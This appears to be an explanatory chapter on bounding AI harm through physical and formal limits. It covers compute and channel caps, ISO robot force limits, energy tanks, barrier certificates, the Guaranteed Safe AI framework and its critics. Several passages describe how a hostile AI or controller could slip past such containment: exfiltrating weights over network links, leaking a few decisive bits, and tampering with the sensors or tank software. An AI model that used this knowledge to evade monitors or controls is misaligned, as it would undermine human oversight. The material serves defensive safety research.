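A limit on operations also does not limit what an AI can do with them. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's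 GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Chips that improve by 40% a year become only 1.7 times as efficient in 18 months, so better hardware explains very little of that 725-fold drop in price. However, prices can fall even when the number of operations doesn't. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium when a level of performance is new and that competition then removes it. The rate of decline also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold for another.

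Measuring performance per unit of power avoids the problem of pricing. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) studied models small enough to run on a user's own machine. As summarised by the investor Tomasz Tunguz in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (2026), their performance per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better chips. On those figures, an operator who kept the same chips and power supply would have got about three times as much useful work from them by downloading newer models.

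Counting operations can also miss improvements in hardware. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A regulator who tracked only 8-bit operations would have missed more than half of the increase in capacity to run agents.

A compute cap still limits the size of the largest training run and the number of copies of a model that can run at the same time. It may prevent a harm that requires a million copies working day and night, but a cap strict enough to prevent a harm that one copy could cause in an afternoon would make the site useless.

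### How many bits a channel can carry

For communication the basic limit is the Shannon-Hartley theorem, named after the engineers Claude Shannon and Ralph Hartley:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is now the channel's capacity in bits per second, B is its bandwidth (the width in hertz of the frequency band it uses), S is the received signal's power and N is the noise power. The theorem assumes random noise of equal strength across the band. A sender with a good enough code can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below C, but not at rates above it.

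A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 Hz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise has a capacity of

3,000 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 30,000 bits per second.

The last analog dial-up modems reached 33,600 bits per second on lines somewhat better than this one. Engineers have thus come very close to the theoretical limit for phone lines, unlike in computing, so a cap calculated from the formula is about as tight as possible.

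Guaranteeing a limit on the communication rate requires bounds on bandwidth, signal power and noise, because limiting power alone gives almost no protection. If the only noise is heat, the noise power is N = kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and B is the bandwidth. As the bandwidth grows, the capacity approaches S / (kT ln 2), where S is the received signal power. The denominator is the same quantity as in Landauer's limit, but here it is the least energy needed to send a bit. At 300 K, a received signal of one milliwatt could in principle carry 3.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second. In practice, the narrow band and the noise keep the rate down, and someone has to make sure that the AI cannot use a wider band.

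No signal travels faster than light, so a controller 3,000 km away cannot receive a warning and reply in less than 20 milliseconds.

None of these formulas contains a term for what a message means or does, so the limit, like the one on energy, holds equally for good and bad policies. A burglar who asks whether a family is away tonight needs only one bit in reply. A few more bits can be very useful to someone who already knows a lot. Someone with a million candidate designs for a weapon, one of which works, can find the working one with 20 truthful yes-or-no answers, because each answer halves the list and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The telephone line could carry those 20 bits in less than a thousandth of a second.

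A very tight cap on an AI's output can still help, because an operator can check every possible message in advance. If the AI can send only n bits, and can't choose when to send them, it can pick between at most 2ⁿ messages. With n = 1, a careful operator can think through what would happen after "yes" and after "no", and ask the question only if both outcomes are acceptable. With n = 10 there are 1,024 cases to check, which is laborious but possible. With n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰, which is too many to check, and even a short sentence takes more than 100 bits in ordinary text encoding. The method therefore suits an AI that answers a few well-chosen questions, but not one that writes letters or code.

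### What power and bandwidth readings can show

Suppose a regulator can meter only a site's power supply and its network cable, and the power meter shows a steady 10 MW for 30 days. The site has used 2.6 × 10¹³ J. If its chips are no better than Rubin processors, it has performed at most about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, even in the 4-bit format. The regulator can safely conclude that nobody carried out a training run of 10²⁸ operations there that month, unless the site had chips 20 times as efficient or a second power supply behind the meter that the regulator missed. But the operator could have done part of a larger run at this site and the rest elsewhere, so the regulator also needs readings from other sites to rule that out.

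The network meter can support a similar conclusion about theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights at 4 bits each make 4 × 10¹² bits. Sending them over a link that carries a million bits a second takes 46 days, so the full set cannot have left through that link within the month unless someone found a way to compress it. A link a thousand times faster could send them in just over an hour. Even the slow link could carry about 60 one-page messages every second, and any one of them could contain instructions for an attack.

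From a low power reading, the regulator could rule out large-scale training in a building, but not the use of a very capable model trained elsewhere. At NVIDIA's site-wide figure of 2.5 kW per processor, a building that draws 10 kW, about as much as four or five electric kettles, can run four Rubin processors. Together they have 1,152 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

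A weather forecast and a search for software flaws can draw the same power and send the same number of bits, so a regulator cannot distinguish them by metering power and data traffic. The regulator would need access to the machines to find out which one is running, and something like chips that require permission to run in order to block one of them.

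## Machines made safe by limiting energy, force or speed

A bruise depends on quantities that engineers can measure, unlike the harm done by a message. A robot that presses a blunt surface against a forearm gently enough does not cause pain, whatever its program was meant to achieve. Engineers in several fields have based safety rules on facts like this, and these rules are the best evidence that a coarse physical bound can give a real guarantee.

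### How fast a robot may touch a person

Most industrial robots work behind fences, but some work next to people and may bump into them. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on how hard those bumps can be, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces how ISO built this text into the 2025 revision of its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218. The method for limiting force became a requirement, and the table of limits for 29 body regions moved into Annex M with its values unchanged. The annex is only informative, but the requirement refers to it, and firms that install such robots now have to measure the forces and pressures of contact. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" and now applies "collaborative" only to applications, because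 the safety of a robot arm depends on what it holds and where it stands.

ISO uses the onset of pain as its threshold for harm. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the limits come partly from researchers at the University of Mainz, who pressed a measuring device against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO doubles the limits, except those for the head.

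To turn a force into a speed, ISO uses a very simple model of a collision. The robot is a mass m_R, the body part is a mass m_H, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v while the person stands still. The spring is shortest, and the force greatest, when both masses move at the same speed. Since the total momentum stays the same, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the kinetic energy at the start leaves

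½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Engineers call μ the reduced mass. The missing energy is in the spring, and a spring that pushes with force F holds F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(μk)

As Zanella and colleagues point out, it makes no difference whether the arm then bounces off, because the greatest force has already passed.

Their example is a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. ISO estimates m_R as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, which gives 5.545 kg for the empty arm. For the forearm, ISO's limit is 160 N, or 320 N in a brief impact, with a stiffness of 40,000 N/m and an effective mass of 2 kg. The reduced mass is then 1.47 kg, and

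v = 320 / √(1.47 × 40,000) ≈ 1.3 m/s.

If the forearm is trapped against a table, it cannot recoil. The robot's whole effective mass then takes the place of μ, the lower limit of 160 N applies, and the permissible speed drops to 0.34 m/s. The same calculation for two other regions gives:

| Body region | Force limit, lasting / brief | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed if free to recoil | Speed if trapped |
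|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 / 65 N | 75,000 N/m | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 / 320 N | 40,000 N/m | 2 kg | 1.3 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Thigh | 220 / 440 N | 50,000 N/m | 75 kg | 0.87 m/s | 0.42 m/s |

Zanella and colleagues report speeds for this arm that are within about 1% of these. The thigh tolerates more force than the forearm, but its speed limit is lower when both are free to move, because ISO counts a standing person's full body weight for the thigh.

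A worst-case guarantee has to use the lowest speed in the table, 0.10 m/s, because a hostile controller could aim for the face of someone leaning against a wall. At that speed the arm can still do some work, but it takes ten seconds to travel a metre. Zanella and colleagues calculate that it could move more than ten times as fast with reliable information about which body part it might hit and whether that part could recoil. That information would come from cameras and software, so the proof would then depend on them.

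The 2025 revision also allows simpler safety electronics in robots that are weak enough. Hartmann and colleagues describe a new Class I for arms that weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 N and move at most 0.25 m/s. The safety functions of these arms need only performance level b, while stronger robots need level d. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and level b means fewer than ten. These rates cover accidental faults, not attacks, and ISO now separately requires an assessment of cyber threats.

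### Where the contact limit fails

A robot holding a sharp tool could obey a force limit and still stab someone, because injury depends on pressure, which is force divided by contact area. The force limits assume a contact area of about 1 cm², over which 160 N produces a pressure of 160 N/cm². Through a screwdriver tip of 1 mm², the same force produces 16,000 N/cm². To keep the pressure below 160 N/cm², the force would have to stay below 1.6 N. The permissible speed is proportional to the contact area, so the 1.3 m/s for a free forearm would fall to 1.3 cm/s.

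*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that ISO/TS 15066 forbids sharp shapes on the robot's surface, and cites work that classes a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. However, a gripper can pick up a sharp object that its designers didn't anticipate. If an AI chooses what to pick up, its choice also affects the contact area, so a safety proof needs a list of everything within the arm's reach.

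The pain threshold is uncertain too. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, found that volunteers began to feel pain below ISO's limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. The limits may therefore allow some pain, but they probably prevent serious injury from blunt contact, at least in adults like the volunteers.

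ISO's estimate of the robot's effective mass ignores the arm's posture. Zanella and colleagues show that the estimate is usually too high, which makes the speed limit stricter than necessary, but in some postures it is too low and the limit is unsafe. In *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics*, Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026) measured impacts directly by staging collisions between a single robot joint and a measuring device. They confirmed that the joint met the ISO limits up to a motor speed of 7,000 revolutions per minute, or about 32 at the joint.

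The v in the formula is the speed of the robot relative to the person. Someone who walks into a motionless arm at 1.4 m/s exceeds the forearm limit, and no restriction on the robot can prevent that. The formula also covers only a single bump, so a robot that taps the same shoulder ten thousand times could stay within the limit each time and still cause an injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, say the model omits friction, shear and the nonlinear behavior of tissue, among other things. They add that prolonged contact requires other measures, such as the duration of the load and the fatigue it causes.

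### Capping the energy behind an unknown controller

A robot that polishes surfaces or plugs in cables is in contact with things all the time, often things its designers know little about. For such robots, control engineers use a property called passivity. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, state it as

dE/dt ≤ p,

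where E is the energy stored in the robot and p is the power flowing into it from whatever it touches. Over time this gives the same limit as for the drone, E₀ + W(t), except that W(t) now includes only energy that comes in through contact. A spring-loaded door closer is passive. A robot with motors on mains power is not, unless something restricts the motors.

A *virtual energy tank* does this for a controller that nobody has inspected. The tank is a number T in the robot's low-level software. At every control step of length Δt, the software works out the power P that the controller's command would deliver and subtracts PΔt from T. When T has fallen to a small reserve, the software disconnects the controller, as *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) explains. If nothing refills the tank, the controller can never deliver more than the initial amount T₀.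 An arm of effective mass m that starts at rest therefore stays below

v = √(2T₀/m),

provided that gravity and bystanders add no energy. A trapped forearm at ISO's 160 N limit absorbs 160²/(2 × 40,000) = 0.32 J. With T₀ = 0.32 J, the Panda cannot exceed 0.34 m/s, the same speed as in the table. As with the weight on the spring, the bound holds whatever policy the controller follows.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, built a gentler version to meet the ISO limits. Their software replaces a forbidden command with the closest one that the remaining energy permits. It also tracks the energy that enters or leaves when a person pushes the arm.

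However, the tank is only a tally kept by software. The motors stay connected to the mains, and if a sensor misreads the force or the accounting code stops running, nothing physical limits the energy to 0.32 J. The proof therefore has to assume that the sensors and this code work correctly, and the AI must not be able to change either.

A tank this small also empties quickly. Wiping a table against 10 N of friction at 0.1 m/s takes 1 J every second, so 0.32 J lasts a third of a second. Designers therefore make tanks larger or let them refill, but a large tank protects very little because it leaves every command unchanged until it is empty. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* describes a tank in that state as little more than a trick for proving passivity on paper. Zanella and colleagues likewise call equating passivity with safety a misconception. A tank with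 100 J satisfies the definition of passivity, but a controller that releases all of it at once can bring the Panda's 5.545 kg to 6 m/s.

The usual remedy is to limit power as well. Huang and colleagues multiply each command by a factor

γ = min(1, P_max/P, T/(PΔt)),

so that neither the power cap P_max nor the remaining energy T is exceeded. With a cap of 5 W, emptying a 100 J tank takes 20 seconds. If an independent safety system notices the motion and stops the arm within a tenth of a second, the controller has delivered only half a joule. Without such a system, the arm could still build up a dangerous speed, only more slowly. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, give a further reason to limit the flow. They say that keeping the tank's level within its bounds is not enough to ensure even passivity.

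### Energy tanks in recent experiments

*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) puts a shield with an energy tank around a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot commands. The network could only propose how heavy, stiff and damped the arm should feel, and the shield corrected these proposals 250 times a second. None of 1,000 adversarial proposals violated the passivity condition after correction, while 50.5% did without it. This is encouraging, but the correction enforces the condition by construction, so the test mainly shows that the code does what the theorem requires.

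Force was harder to control. When the researchers fed the shield random proposals, only 79.2% of 144 simulated trials stayed within the limits on force and passivity. In another simulation, where the network made sensible proposals, 95.3% of trials did. None of those trials violated passivity, so the failures must have come from excessive force or torque. On the real robot, none of the three controllers tested exceeded the force thresholds in any attempt. With the shield, the robot inserted a connector in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 of 30 for an ordinary energy-tank controller.

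Huang and colleagues had a real Panda robot arm slide a tool through a maze it had not seen before, guided only by touch. A network that planned whole trajectories succeeded 89% of the time, and one that chose each small step separately succeeded 60% of the time. Both had the same energy tank, so the difference reflects the planning. The measured power exceeded the cap 2.3% of the time with the first network and 3.1% with the second. These violations matter more for a guarantee than the success rates do, because a worst-case bound allows none.

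*Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy. When the researchers subjected a robot with a 1 J energy tank to an impact, it violated the passivity inequality by 1.17 J, more than the tank's capacity. They also saw sudden fast motion at start-up and chattering, a rapid switching back and forth. They were comparing the tank with their own method, which did better, so another team might have tuned the tank more favorably. Still, the result shows how far an implemented tank can depart from the one in the proof.

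### Circuits too weak to ignite a gas

In a refinery or a mine, a spark from a faulty sensor can cause an explosion. IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023), the current international standard, covers "intrinsically safe" circuits, which cannot themselves ignite the surrounding gas.

A capacitor of capacitance C at voltage V stores CV²/2 of energy, and a coil of inductance L carrying current I stores LI²/2. A short circuit or a broken wire can release this energy as a spark. As EEPower's *intrinsic safety 101* explains, wiring always has some capacitance and inductance, so even a plain cable stores energy.

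The harm threshold is the smallest spark energy that ignites the gas. ByteSnap's *Intrinsically Safe Energy Storage Calculator*, a tool from an electronics design firm, uses 180 microjoules for the least sensitive group of gases, which includes propane, and 40 for the most sensitive, which includes hydrogen. It adds a safety factor of 1.5 for the stricter levels of protection. For hydrogen that leaves about 27 microjoules. At 24 volts, the largest permissible capacitance is then

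C = 2 × 0.000027 / 24² ≈ 93 nanofarads.

A cable with 0.2 nanofarads per metre uses up this allowance in about 460 metres. At a current of 0.1 amperes, the same energy allows an inductance of about 5 millihenries.

The plant's power supply can deliver far more than 27 microjoules, so engineers put a barrier between the supply and the sensor. A typical barrier has diodes that limit the voltage, a resistor that limits the current and a fuse. If the designers have accounted for the highest voltage and current that any part can reach, no program running on the sensor can produce an igniting spark. A sensor needs very little energy to do its job, so the limit barely reduces its usefulness.

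The simple formulas are not enough for certification. ByteSnap warns that its calculator ignores complex interactions between faults and that an accredited laboratory has to test the circuit with real sparks. A hot surface can ignite gas without a spark, so IEC also requires an assessment of surface temperatures. Some circuits are safe only on battery power with the mains disconnected, and a worker who plugs in the charger in the wrong place invalidates the proof. The Indian standards body BIS (2024) notes another assumption in the current text, that designers need not count brief rises above the stated voltages and currents.

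### A fuse that melts

Many household appliances contain a thermal fuse, in which a pellet of an organic compound holds a spring in place. When the pellet melts, the spring opens the circuit permanently. The melting point is a property of the compound, and no command to the appliance can change it.

Suppose a 1,000 W heating element warms half a kilogram of aluminium next to some paper, which catches fire at roughly 230 °C. Aluminium takes about 900 J per kilogram for each degree, so the metal warms by at most 2.2 °C a second. A thermal fuse cuts the current when a pellet inside it melts at 152 °C. If the pellet's temperature lags ten seconds behind the metal's, the metal reaches about 174 °C before the current stops, and the paper does not catch fire. But if the fuse has come loose and the lag is a minute, the metal can reach 285 °C, which is hot enough to ignite the paper. A proof that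 the heater is safe therefore has to assume good thermal contact as well as a reliable melting point.

A malicious program could still hold the temperature at 150 °C all day, which is hot enough to burn a hand. The fuse protects against fire because somebody chose its melting point to prevent fire.

### Young's proposal for AI

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes extending this approach to AI systems with bodies. Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, doubts that anyone can fully specify harm in software, and wants hardware to limit a machine's speed, force and reach regardless of the state of its software. These limits would work like a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high and does not respond to persuasion.

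The three-page paper is a research agenda, and Young reports no experiments or finished device. One particularly useful suggestion is that researchers go through existing robots and record which safety limits are physically verifiable and which depend on software. Young thinks this is probably too large a task for a single dissertation.

Much of the engineering described above would do poorly in such a survey. An energy tank is software, and programmable safety controllers often enforce robots' speed limits. These controllers are separate from the main program but are still computers. The thermal fuse and the intrinsically safe circuit would do better. Some robot limits could also be mechanical. A slipping clutch, like the one in an electric screwdriver, limits the torque at a joint. Bolting an arm to the floor limits its reach, but the arm can still throw things farther. An object released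 horizontally at 1.5 m/s from a height of one metre lands about 70 cm away.

### When a coarse bound is enough

The successful cases share three conditions. The harm is itself a physical quantity, or follows directly from one, and people have measured the level at which harm begins. The energy source is enclosed, so the machine cannot draw more energy than the proof allows for. The machine can also still do its job below the harm threshold, which was the difficulty with the drone.

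These conditions can fail separately. An intrinsically safe gas sensor cannot ignite hydrogen, but it can wrongly indicate that a room full of hydrogen is safe to enter with a welding torch. As with the messages to the infusion pump, the harm does not depend on how much energy the signal carries.

A robot arm limited to 50 N does not meet the enclosure condition if it can reach the start button of an industrial press. Pressing the button takes perhaps 5 N, and the press then applies a much larger force of its own. Moving the button out of the arm's reach, or putting it behind a locked cover, would restore the guarantee, provided the arm could not throw something at the button.

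Limiting blade pressure cannot make a kitchen robot that cuts up chickens safe, because human skin and chicken skin are so similar that any pressure that cuts chicken can also cut a person. The owner can put the blade in an enclosure that opens only when the blade has stopped, as manufacturers of food processors do. The protection then comes from keeping hands away from the blade, so a proof of safety has to describe how the lid, switch and motor work together.

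A robot that lifts patients out of bed can hold them without hurting them, but it can also drop them. Holding an 80 kg person takes about 780 N, far above the ISO limit for any body region. Spread over 1,000 cm² of padded support, that force produces a pressure of less than 1 N/cm², which is harmless. But a patient one metre above the floor has 780 J of potential energy, which the robot can release by letting go, without using its motors. A cap on the robot's force or power would not prevent the fall unless it was strict enough to rule out lifting, which would make the robot useless. The designer could add a brake that locks when the power fails, but would then have to show that the brake holds in every position the arm can reach.

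## Adding a model of how the system behaves

To show that a patient-lifting robot won't drop anyone, a designer has to know how its joints, motors and brakes work together. Similarly, conservation of energy limits how far a car can go on a tank of fuel, but showing that the car can stop before it hits a parked truck requires a dynamical model, which can be very simple.

### Stopping distance

Suppose a car travels at speed v. After the decision to brake, a delay τ passes before the brakes take hold, and then the car slows down at a steady rate a. During the delay it covers a distance vτ. It then needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/2a. The total is

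d = vτ + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a 0.5 s delay before braking at 6 m/s², the car stops within 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 m. On ice, where the car may brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 10 + 200 = 210 m.

Real braking is never perfectly steady, but a worst-case guarantee needs only a minimum braking rate. If the delay is at most 0.5 s, the car doesn't speed up during it, and the braking is at least 6 m/s² from then on, the car stops within 43.3 m. This doesn't require simulating the tyres or the brake fluid, but someone does have to check that the road provides enough friction, because no conservation law guarantees it. On level ground, friction limits braking to μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s², so braking at 6 m/s² requires a μ of at least 0.61.

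A safe distance also depends on what others may do. Suppose the car follows another at the same speed, and the car in front can't brake harder than 8 m/s². The front car needs at least 25 m to stop, so a gap of 43.3 − 25 = 18.3 m is enough. If the front car can stop instantly by hitting a wall, the gap must be the full 43.3 m. If an oncoming driver in the same lane never brakes, no gap is enough. The proof therefore needs a lower limit on friction and some limit on other people's behavior, but it doesn't need an exact prediction of either.

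### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple and 16 co-authors published in May 2024, sets out a general scheme for such guarantees, with three parts. The *world model* predicts mathematically how each possible output of the AI would affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. For the car, the world model consists of the bounds on delay, friction and other traffic, the specification is that the car never hits anything, and the algebra above serves as the verifier.

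The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more outcomes than can actually happen. Leaving pedestrians out of the model would make the car's proof easier, but the proof wouldn't apply to most streets.

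Dalrymple and his co-authors rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully. Level 0 has no model, only assumptions implicit in the AI's training data. Level 1 is a neural network trained to simulate the world. Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Engineers can mix the levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of a sensor with a much weaker one of the people around it.

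The paper calls the approach based on fundamental physics very ambitious, mainly because of the computation it would take. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described sound abstractions of physical laws as challenging to construct. Learned simulators are much easier to obtain, but good predictions alone don't make them safe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, points out that errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and execution, and can persist when the system updates itself.

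### Allowing for more than can happen

A *sound over-approximation* is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Let F(x) be the set of states that the model allows one step after state x. The model is sound if, whenever the real system is in a state x, its next state lies in F(x).

A verifier can use such a model to compute the *reachable set*, which contains every state the system might get into:

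1. Start with a set that contains every state the system might be in now.
2. Apply F to every state in the set.
3. Enclose the result in a shape that is easy to compute with, such as a box. This may add states but must never remove any.
4. Repeat for as many steps as the guarantee should cover.
5. Check whether any of the sets contains a harmful state.

If none of the computed states involves the harm in question, the real system can't cause that harm within the period covered, because its actual state is in the computed set at every step. If one does, the system may still be safe, because the model may allow harmful states that the real system can't reach.

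For a car that has just begun to brake from 20 m/s, at a rate that may vary between 6 and 8 m/s², the sets look like this:

| Time since the brakes took hold | Speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 12 to 14 m/s | 16 to 17 m |
| 2 s | 4 to 8 m/s | 24 to 28 m |
| 3 s | 0 to 2 m/s | 25 to 33 m |
| 4 s | 0 m/s | 25 to 33.3 m |

A truck parked 35 m ahead of the car when the brakes take hold is therefore safe. For a truck 30 m ahead the proof fails, although the car will stop in time if the brakes work well. The box for 2 seconds also includes a car still doing 8 m/s after only 24 m, which is impossible because a car going that fast must have braked at the lowest rate throughout and so covered 28 m. Including this extra state doesn't affect the result here, because it isn't the one that determines how far the car can get.

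### How a sound bound becomes useless

In other calculations extra states can do a lot of damage, as a small textbook example shows. Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers. To subtract one range from another, it takes the lowest value of the first minus the highest of the second, and then the reverse. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is obviously 0, but the rule gives

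[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1],

because it treats the two x's as unrelated. The answer is sound, since 0 lies in the range, but nobody could use it to show that the quantity stays below one half.

If two train carriages are coupled 20 m apart and the rear one is somewhere between 0 and 100 m along a track, the front one is between 20 and 120 m. Interval arithmetic puts the gap between them anywhere from −80 to 120 m, so a verifier that relied on it could not rule out that the carriages had passed through each other. Simplifying the formula for the gap before applying the intervals solves the problem in this case. In larger calculations, verifiers can track how quantities depend on each other, but this takes more computation. There is also a mathematical proof that, for any neural network that classifies just three points, plain interval analysis can't prove some true statement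 about those points.

Boxes can also grow at every step. Suppose an object on a turntable is known to lie within a square 1 mm wide. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If the verifier continues from that box, the next eighth of a turn adds another factor of √2. The box is 16 mm wide after one full turn and about 4 m wide after three, although the object still lies within a square 1 mm wide.

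Better mathematics can fix these two problems, but it can't help when a bound is loose because of the range of things that can physically happen. A pedestrian standing on the pavement 2 m from a car's path, and able to step out at 3 m/s, could be in the path in two thirds of a second. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay, it can stop in that time only from 1 m/s or less. A driverless car that had to allow for everything a pedestrian is physically able to do would therefore have to drive through towns at less than walking pace.

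Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a well-known set of formal rules for driverless cars, avoids this by assuming that pedestrians and other drivers behave within reasonable limits. Under that assumption, roughly speaking, a car that obeys the rules won't be at fault in a collision, provided its sensors work. This is useful, but the car could still hit a child who runs into the road.

### Barrier certificates

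Step-by-step calculation covers only as many steps as the verifier computes. A *barrier certificate* can cover an unlimited time. It is a function B of the system's state with three properties:

- B is zero or less in every state the system can start from.
- B is greater than zero in every harmful state.
- B never increases along any motion that the model allows.

A system whose value starts at or below zero can then never rise above zero, so it never reaches a harmful state. The energy of the weight on a spring, minus a suitable constant, works this way.

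For a braking car with speed v and s metres left to a parked truck, one can use

B = v²/(2a) − s,

where a is the lowest braking rate that the road allows. If the car starts with enough room to stop, B is at most zero. If it hits the truck, s is zero and v is not, so B is positive. Now let b be the actual braking rate. The speed falls at the rate b and the distance shrinks at the rate v, so

dB/dt = −vb/a + v = v(1 − b/a),

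which is never positive as long as b is at least a. The proof is complete, and nobody has had to work out the car's path. But if the designer assumed 6 m/s² and the road is icy, with b = 1 m/s², B rises at the rate 5v/6 and the certificate is void.

For complicated systems, a suitable function can be very hard to find, but checking one is much easier. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British public funding agency ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency). Her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), proposes letting AI search for the function, for example by training a neural network to serve as the certificate, while a small trusted program checks it. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a wrong certificate fails the check. However, the check only compares the certificate with the model, so it won't reveal that the model describes the wrong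 road.

With the same kind of function, a simple device can supervise a controller that nobody understands. Suppose an AI works the accelerator of a car on a straight road, and a small program checks the situation every tenth of a second. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s². By the next check it may have covered 2 m and reached 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 44.5 m to stop. If at least 46.5 m of road are clear, the program can leave the AI in control for another tenth of a second. Otherwise it takes over and brakes. The guarantee holds for every policy the AI might follow, including a hostile one, as long as the AI can't interfere with the program, the brakes or the sensors.

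### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is Perseverance, a rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. Their proofs did not cover the descent itself or the effects of a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, and says that about half of all missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

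Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that a guarantee is always about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. The statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. The braking example supports her argument, since a lower limit on friction is enough. Perseverance is weak evidence that physical proofs are impossible, because the engineers used PropCheck only on software. It does show how little a proof about software may contribute to the safety of a whole mission.

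The second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dickson says that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single, very simple cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

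Ammann replies that many questions don't require this much detail. To guarantee that a virus can't infect anyone, one could test each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, simulating only a tiny patch of membrane each time. If no combination lets the virus in, it is harmless to people. Because the test is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It requires much less simulation than modelling a whole body, but it still needs a sound model of how proteins interact, and Ammann concedes that the larger defence system she bases on it is beyond current capabilities. Even a perfect test of cell entry would not detect toxins or crop diseases.

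Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that can beat most human players. Its engineers trained it in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs. She says this abstraction has no certified error bound. The robot is evidence that crude models can predict well on average, which few people doubt, but not that anyone can guarantee a limit on their errors.

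Dickson's third objection is that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce about a billion terabytes. Ammann again answers that a bound requires much less information than a forecast. Steps 1 to 5 above start with a set of possible states, so it is enough to know that the true state is in that set. But a set wide enough to be certain to include the true state may also include states that lead to harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself notes that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe.

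Dickson also expects any guarantees about the physical world to be rough and short-lived. Ammann thinks such brief guarantees can be very useful, and refers to the "black-box simplex" design, in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. The car whose brakes take over is an example. She would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches the system to a more cautious mode if they diverge.

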